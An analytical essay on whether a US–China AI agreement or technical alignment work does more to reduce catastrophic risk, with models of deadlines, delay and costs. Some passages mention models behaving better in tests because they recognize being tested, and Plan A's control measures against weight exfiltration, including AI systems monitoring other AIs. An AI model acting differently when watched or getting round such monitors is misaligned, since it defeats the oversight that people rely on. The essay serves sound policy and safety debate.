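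The result surprised even people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who led the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks it is the most important news about AI risk in years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI must be helping the researchers themselves:

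1. A model's abilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Because the figures are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labor and from compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the boost to labor has to be the square of the boost to efficiency, or 4 to 9 times.
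3. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, so the boost must keep growing. Cotra's rough guess for today is 10 times.

Anthropic's employees informally report a roughly twelvefold boost. Cotra compares a tenfold boost to living ten days for every day that passes outside the building.

If the acceleration is self-reinforcing, Cotra writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year." That extrapolation is based on a short period at one company and could easily be wrong. But even much milder assumptions shorten the deadline a lot. If progress continues at twice the old pace, something that was four years away is now two years away. If the pace starts at double and then keeps doubling every year, it is about 15 months away.

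Google DeepMind gave a different account of its own progress, reporting in October that it saw no significant speedup, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and although AI wrote most of the code, a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. A few weeks later, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited its recent gains and faster releases partly to recursive self-improvement, according to Faridi's *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

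The two statements may both be true, since AI can help with a lot of work before it changes the overall trend, and the later remark may reflect newer models. A measured index is better evidence than an executive's remark in an interview. But METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that the industry as a whole has sped up less than Anthropic. It would be reasonable to plan for a deadline somewhat closer than it looked in 2025, with a real chance that it is very close.

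People may also notice too late that they have reached a danger point. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI, which applies when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR published this on November 5. If a treaty had required both countries to slow down at that threshold, American companies might have kept going for almost four months before anyone established that the rule applied, even with METR's staff on site.

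### Which task suffers more from a short deadline

AI shortens the deadline for both tasks, but it speeds up only some of the work. A researcher with ten times as much effective labor can write code and run analyses much faster. Negotiators still have to wait for their leaders to decide, and AI can't make those decisions for them. The United States and China took four months just to go from announcing a dialogue to announcing an incident channel.

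If labor and experiment compute matter equally, as Cotra assumes, and alignment research keeps the same share of compute, its pace rises with the square root of the boost to labor. A tenfold boost would make alignment research about 3.2 times as fast, more than enough to keep up with a doubling in capabilities. A fourfold boost would be just enough, while a twofold boost would make it only 1.4 times as fast, too slow to keep up.

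Some alignment work, such as running experiments on current models, probably gets a boost near the top of this range. Judging whether the results will hold for a superintelligence probably gets a much smaller one, because people have to do the final checking. A fast takeoff would therefore produce a lot of alignment research but leave people little time to decide which results to believe.

How soon an agreement could take effect depends largely on its design. Factories can't build sealed monitoring devices as quickly as developers can write software, but an agreement to switch off the largest clusters wouldn't have to wait for new technology. The talks that led to the SALT I treaty took two and a half years, but governments can move quickly when they want to. In 1963, the final round of negotiations on banning most nuclear tests took less than two weeks, after years of failed attempts.

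With today's leaders, a short deadline hurts the chances of an agreement more than the chances of solving alignment, because neither government is close to accepting a limit and neither seems to be in a hurry. If something changed the leaders' minds, the deadline would hurt alignment more. A frightening event can change a president's priorities within a week, but researchers would still lack the scientific understanding that alignment requires.

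Grace gives several reasons to value even a short delay. A year is "eight billion extra person years of time", so only a tiny part of it has to be useful. Geopolitics and public opinion can also change a lot in a year. In February 2020, for example, people changed their minds very quickly as evidence about the new coronavirus piled up. And a government that secures a one-year delay may be able to secure another.

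### Whether warning incidents help

Events in 2026 encouraged both groups. Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for communicating about incidents, and within months developers released models that behaved much better in tests. That improvement may be partly because the models recognized the tests.

An incident gives alignment researchers a specific failure to study and gives diplomats a reason for their leaders to listen. It probably helps diplomacy more, at least at first, because many officials, unlike the researchers, did not already believe that models could misbehave.

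But not every warning encourages cooperation. Both governments learn that they share a problem when a model does something dangerous against its developer's wishes, while a model that shows it can find secret flaws in a rival's computers may lead each government to decide that it needs one too. Claude Mythos had both effects, making Washington more willing to talk but also alarming Beijing.

Warnings also lose their effect over time. A commenter on Grace's 2026 post about coordination sees a little hope in Mythos, because even the people who meet at Davos can now "feel the icy hand of superior nonhuman intelligence". The commenter also recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019 because a world full of fluent machines seemed unthinkable. Such machines are now everywhere, and most people are used to them. If each alarming model seems ordinary a year later, leaders who wait for an event that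 frightens everyone could end up waiting until there is a catastrophe.

### What surveys can add

It would help to have two probabilities, one for an agreement and one for successful alignment, from the same people at the same time. The best-known survey doesn't provide them. Grace reports that the median machine-learning researcher in the 2022 survey gave AI a 5 to 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. The range comes from differently worded questions, which the survey put to different groups of respondents that summer:

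| What the question asked about | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity | 5% |
| The same outcome, caused by people's inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% |

The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, yet its median estimate was twice as high. The respondents evidently didn't have precise probabilities in mind, and the wording affected their answers about as much as anything they knew.

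Neither answer is an estimate of the chance that alignment will succeed. Someone who answers 5 percent may think alignment is easy, or may think it is very hard but that nobody will build such systems or that governments will step in first. The survey also had no question about an agreement between governments, so it covers at most half of the comparison.

A useful pair of questions would have the same deadline and each name a specific result. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that the United States and China will have a verified limit on frontier training in force by the end of 2028. They could also estimate the chance that, if somebody builds superintelligence by then without such a limit, it will do what its developers intend. Without that condition, a forecaster might give alignment a low chance of success only because they expected the agreement to work.

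## How an agreement and alignment affect each other

An agreement and alignment are alternatives only in extreme cases. A permanent ban on superintelligence would remove the need to align it, and a complete alignment solution that every developer used would remove the need for a deal to prevent loss of control. In other cases, an agreement gives researchers time to solve alignment, and if they succeed, governments can end the agreement safely. Progress on one can also weaken support for the other.

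### What the extra time is for

The most detailed plan for combining the two is Plan A, published in July 2026. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, through what Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes as a "verified slowdown". In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan, explains how the two countries would use the time:

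1. They move almost all AI chips into data centers that both sides can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, they begin raising a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts.
4. They put huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment. The data centers have such slow network connections that copying a model's parameters out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for misbehavior.

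If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause can continue. Alexander also expects the deal to make this research easier to supervise, because developers who aren't racing have less reason to switch to systems whose written reasoning people can't read.

Slowing AI development reduces the danger only if people learn more about safety in the meantime. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a capable model around, which adds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which adds up with each gain in capability. Without learning, a slower path would only add months of exposure. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers. In Gan's model, a year of safety research cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

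In the model, when three labs race, the dangerous period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common speed limit that maximizes the labs' joint payoff, the period lengthens to 69 months and the chance falls to 4 percent. The 75 percent figure and the estimate behind the speed of learning are both assumptions taken from the AI Futures Project, so the results illustrate how delay could help and are not a forecast.

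People who want a slowdown disagree about how to use the time. Carlsmith thinks the main goal should be alignment research on real AI systems, with AIs doing much of the work. Yudkowsky and Soares would try to make people more intelligent, because they doubt that today's geniuses are smart enough to solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most versions of that plan to take more than a decade, so its supporters need a much longer agreement.

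A ban without alignment would have to last indefinitely. Alexander doubts that a ban could last that long, because arms agreements tend to collapse and dangerous systems keep getting cheaper to train. Plan A therefore aims to finish within a decade or two.

### Why alignment may need an agreement

A safe system may cost more to build than an unsafe one. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview from July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project compares the extra cost to that of seat belts and airbags. Safety can also add time, because developers may have to train a model for longer, or abandon a training run and start again. Kokotajlo suspects that nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

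If so, a method that works could still go unused. Five leading AI developers and the chip company Nvidia promised safety controls and audits when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it won't slow the race because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up.

In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its compute that goes to safety from 5 to 25 percent without a speed limit, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to about 54 percent. This result depends largely on the assumption that using five times as much compute for safety makes learning only about 1.6 times as fast. Someone who thinks alignment researchers are held back mainly by a lack of compute should expect a much bigger benefit.

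Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people skimp on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had more than 300 people play a development race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely, or move one and a half steps and earn more but have a higher chance of a setback after winning. The maximum chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

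Players were no more careful at 90 percent than at 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict what they chose. They were more likely to take the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and falling behind also seemed to make them more likely to take it. The patterns involving opponents and race position are tentative because they emerged only after the original hypotheses had failed. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas losing control of AI would hurt everyone. Still, the experiment suggests that telling a racer about the danger may encourage less caution than showing it that its rival is being careful.

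Alignment also doesn't determine whose intentions the AI serves. A perfectly obedient system would help a president stay in office illegally if the president controlled it. Kokotajlo worries that one to three companies could take over most of the world's jobs while choosing their AIs' values in secret. An agreement could require developers to publish the values and instructions they train into their models, which would make it harder to build in a hidden loyalty. But an agreement between two governments might do little to protect citizens from those governments.

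### How progress on one changes the wish for the other

Partial success in alignment could make an agreement harder to keep. In the earlier example, mutual restraint carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, and it was stable without enforcement only if racing carried a risk of at least about 33 percent. Suppose alignment research cuts racing's risk from 40 to 25 percent. Each country would then gain by racing against a restrained rival, so an agreement that rested only on shared fear could collapse. If it did, progress in alignment would have raised the actual risk from 5 to 25 percent.

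*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly suggests that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger, because selfish actors respond by taking bigger risks. The problem is worst when the risk from racing is in the middle of the range. If research cut that risk below 5 percent, losing the agreement would no longer increase the danger in this example. Good inspections could also keep the agreement in place while the risk was falling.

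Alignment research can also make both governments more willing to agree when it produces evidence of danger. Showing that a promising alignment method fails on a more capable model gives a negotiator something much more specific to cite than a general fear of superintelligence. So researchers who hope for an agreement have a reason to publish their failures as well as their successes.

Testing may be the most useful link between alignment research and an agreement. If researchers found a reliable test for alignment, a treaty could require every new model to pass it. Without a test, inspectors would have no way to check whether developers had aligned their systems. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes that auditors certify models against common standards for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. The rules would cover Chinese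 open-weight models, and American cloud companies and model-sharing platforms could host only the certified ones.

Current tests aren't reliable enough to depend on that heavily, since models often recognize when they are being tested. Carlsmith also argues that, while a company can show its secrets to a domestic regulator that isn't in the race, some examiners under a US–China agreement would come from the rival country or might secretly work for it. Whatever they learned could speed up a hidden project there. So a treaty that lets countries proceed once they have shown that doing so is safe may be harder to run than one that requires them to stop.

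### Where extra effort does more good

Suppose alignment has a 15 percent chance of being solved each year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of solving it within three years is 1 − 0.85³, or 39 percent, and within ten years it is 80 percent. An agreement that extended the time available from three years to ten would therefore raise the chance of solving it by about 42 percentage points.

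An effort with a one-in-five chance of producing such an agreement would add a fifth of that, or about 8 points. An effort that raised the yearly chance of solving alignment from 15 to 18 percent, with no extra time, would add about 6 points. So the diplomatic effort does more good in this example, even though it would probably fail.

The comparison depends on how hard alignment is. In this table, the alignment effort always raises the yearly chance by a fifth:

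| Yearly chance of solving alignment | Solved within 3 years | Solved within 10 years | Gain from a 20% chance of seven more years | Gain from better research over 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 9% | 26% | 3.5 points | 1.7 points |
| 15% | 39% | 80% | 8.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 40% | 78% | 99% | 4.2 points | 7.5 points |

If alignment is fairly easy, researchers will probably solve it within three years, and improving their chances in that time is worth more than a small chance of getting more time. If it is hard, three years will not be enough, even with better research.

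The table also suggests that the harder alignment is, the more an agreement and alignment research add to each other's value. In the 3 percent row, the improvement in research adds 1.7 points over three years but 4.4 points over ten, so an agreement makes alignment work more valuable. In the 40 percent row, the same kind of improvement adds 7.5 points over three years but only about half a point over ten, because a decade would almost certainly be enough without the improvement.

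The assumptions about the agreement matter just as much. With a 15 percent yearly chance of solving alignment, a diplomatic effort that added only a 10 percent chance of an agreement would add about 4 points, less than the research. If the agreement provided two extra years instead of seven, a 20 percent chance of it would add only 3.4 points.

A 20 percent increase is a lot to expect from any one effort. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A puts the total chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo gives roughly a 15 percent chance of catastrophe even if it does happen. But most people choose between much smaller contributions. Raising the chance of the ten-year agreement by one percentage point would add about 0.4 points, the same as raising the yearly chance of solving alignment from 15 to 15.2 percent.

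The calculation leaves out a lot:

- The yearly chance of success won't stay constant. Carlsmith expects the first few years of a slowdown to be the most valuable, while more capable AI researchers could make later years more productive.
- An agreement could slow alignment research by banning useful experiments, or speed it up by letting rivals share their results.
- Solving alignment helps only if people recognize the solution and developers use it.
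- Slowing down has costs of its own.

### The costs of slowing down

**Delayed benefits.** Safe superintelligence might cure diseases that kill millions of people every year. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and concludes that people alive today should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy under many assumptions is to move quickly to human-level AI, then pause briefly before full deployment.

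Carlsmith accepts that delaying superintelligence has downsides but thinks a delay of a few years would be worth it. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. He also assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of another existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Even if safe superintelligence would end both dangers, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

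In the 15 percent example, delay easily meets that threshold at first. Suppose that failure kills everyone and that governments have to set the length of the delay in advance because nobody can tell when alignment has been solved. The fourth year then cuts the risk by about 9 percentage points, and each further year saves more lives than are lost during it until about the eighteenth. The limit is about 11 years if the yearly death rate is 2.5 percent, the figure Bostrom uses when he assumes people have 40 years left on average.

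These calculations include only people now alive. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that it omits other important factors, and concern for future generations would usually justify a longer delay. But the calculations are a reason not to demand absolute proof of safety before anyone continues. If superintelligence could have saved the 60 million people who die in a year, delaying it by a year would mean those deaths even if the delay barely reduced the risk from AI.

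A slowdown can be followed by a sudden jump, because chips and methods can pile up in the meantime. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, so it grows tenfold in about 20 months. A lab that halves the share it devotes to capability research reaches the end of the dangerous period only four months later than it otherwise would, because it has more compute at each later stage. Kokotajlo warns that if an agreement collapsed, the race could resume with 10 or 100 times as much compute and move much faster.

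Grace describes an older form of this argument, that fast progress now might be smoother and therefore safer. On the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the page *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* calls racing ahead for this reason "suicidal", because researchers are too far from solving alignment.

Plan A's more direct answer is to make the buildup reversible. Each country could hold a switch that disables the other's new data centers. Or the United States could build its new centers in Mongolia and China could build its own in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without attacking the owner's homeland. Either arrangement would remove much of the danger if it worked. But each government would have to give its rival the power to disable or destroy some of its most valuable property, which seems even harder to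 accept than inspections. A limit on chip production would be simpler, though it would also reduce the benefits of existing AI.

If algorithms keep improving, cheating on an agreement gets easier, because a secret project needs fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped advancing, a cheat with 10 percent of the leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent would take about four and a half.

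The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. It thinks China could hide about 1.5 percent of existing chips, and that a project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. By the eight-month rule, such a project would catch up with a paused rival in about four years. The estimates differ partly because catching up with a rival isn't enough to gain a decisive advantage over it. Carlsmith also expects algorithms to improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would work on them and experiments would get less compute.

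A related worry is that if democracies slow down and authoritarian countries don't, the authoritarian countries might eventually gain lasting military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too unwilling to take this seriously. Kokotajlo replies that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. That is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but it would stop being true if they caught up.

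Carlsmith worries that enforcing an AI slowdown could concentrate power, because the states enforcing it would also control the most powerful AI. Countries have no neutral enforcer comparable to an aviation regulator, which can ground unsafe planes without owning any. Checking that nobody was secretly improving algorithms might also require a frightening amount of surveillance.

A race concentrates power as well, since the winner could dominate everyone else. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies and giving their powers an expiration date. Plan A would let companies in several countries reach the same level of capability. These measures would help, but they would make an agreement more complicated. A government that has won control of the most powerful AI may also not want its authority to expire.

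### Aligned systems in conflict

Solving alignment would not by itself prevent conflict. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, an article for the research group Center on Long-Term Risk, Torges argues that the AI systems of rival developers could do exactly what their owners want and still cause a disaster together. The article's main example is the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the American and Soviet governments nearly started a nuclear war that both thought would be a moral catastrophe.

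Greater intelligence might not help two AIs avoid war, because they can disagree about what counts as a fair deal. For example, one AI might offer 40 percent of a disputed territory when the other has committed itself to refusing anything below 45 percent. They would go to war, although both would have preferred either division to fighting. The commitment may have been sensible, since a system that accepts any offer is easy to exploit. The AIs could try to agree on a rule for dividing things first, but each rule favors one of them, so they would have the same problem choosing a rule. One AI could also mistake the other's serious threat for a bluff.

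Torges thinks AI systems developed separately are more likely to have incompatible ideas of fairness, and finds a rough parallel among people. In one game, a player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player rejects the split, both get nothing. Western students' average offers were usually 42 to 48 percent, while averages across 15 small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 percent. This is weak evidence about AI, but it makes Torges's claim more plausible.

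Developers can prevent such conflicts by making their systems compatible, for instance by training them in shared environments where they negotiate with one another, or by building one joint system. Torges prefers a joint system, because it would have no counterpart to bargain with, but suspects that developers would choose compatibility. For the United States and China, compatibility seems much more realistic, because a joint system would greatly concentrate power.

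Rules for bargaining between AIs may be easier to agree on early, because developers today don't know which rules would favor them and so have less to fight over than their future systems will. In Alexander's account of Plan A, the AIs of different countries bargain among themselves to resolve conflicts over values, in ways people can't follow. If Torges is right, people should settle some of the rules before leaving the bargaining to AIs.

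### Sharing alignment research

The United States has helped a rival make dangerous technology safer before, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links in the early 1960s. These devices prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) explains that this was possible because both countries benefited and the early designs were simple enough to describe without giving away weapons secrets.

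Alignment methods are hard to separate from the technology they make safe. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. Even a testing method can help a rival. Researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its performance on many tasks, and developers then built the instruction into their products. Sharing alignment research could therefore leave less time to solve alignment.

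Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks: cooperation might advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, reveal other secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. They judge four areas of work against these risks:

| Area of work | How suitable it looks | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI | Better | Mostly confirms what a developer already knows |
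| Common safety procedures | Better | Mostly writes down knowledge both sides have |
| Shared computers and software | Harder | A rival could use them to build more capable AI |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | Harder | May reveal security secrets or ways to get more out of a model |

What the world most needs from alignment research is new methods for training a superintelligence to be honest, and these don't fit neatly into any of these areas. The safest things to share are therefore more useful for an agreement than for alignment.

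Plan A would go much further. Kokotajlo wants companies to publish "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders can check their safety work. Gan's model gives this some support. If every lab immediately published what it learned about making AI more capable, no lab could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. Real publication would fall well short of that, because labs would delay some results and hide others. A country with a secret project could also use the published results without publishing its own. Complete openness therefore looks much safer when combined with inspections and a speed limit.

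Informal cooperation among researchers is already common. China has been the largest foreign source of coauthors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although most American papers in the field have no foreign coauthors. Companies find it harder to cooperate. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's publicly available models. If two American companies had trouble arranging those tests, American and Chinese companies will find it much harder to arrange tests of secret models.

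Joint work on verification would be a natural next step for the official dialogue, since each country will want to help design the monitoring equipment. Bucknall and colleagues warn that one side could hide a flaw in the equipment and use it to fake compliance. They suggest developing the equipment in public and paying large rewards to anyone who finds such a flaw.
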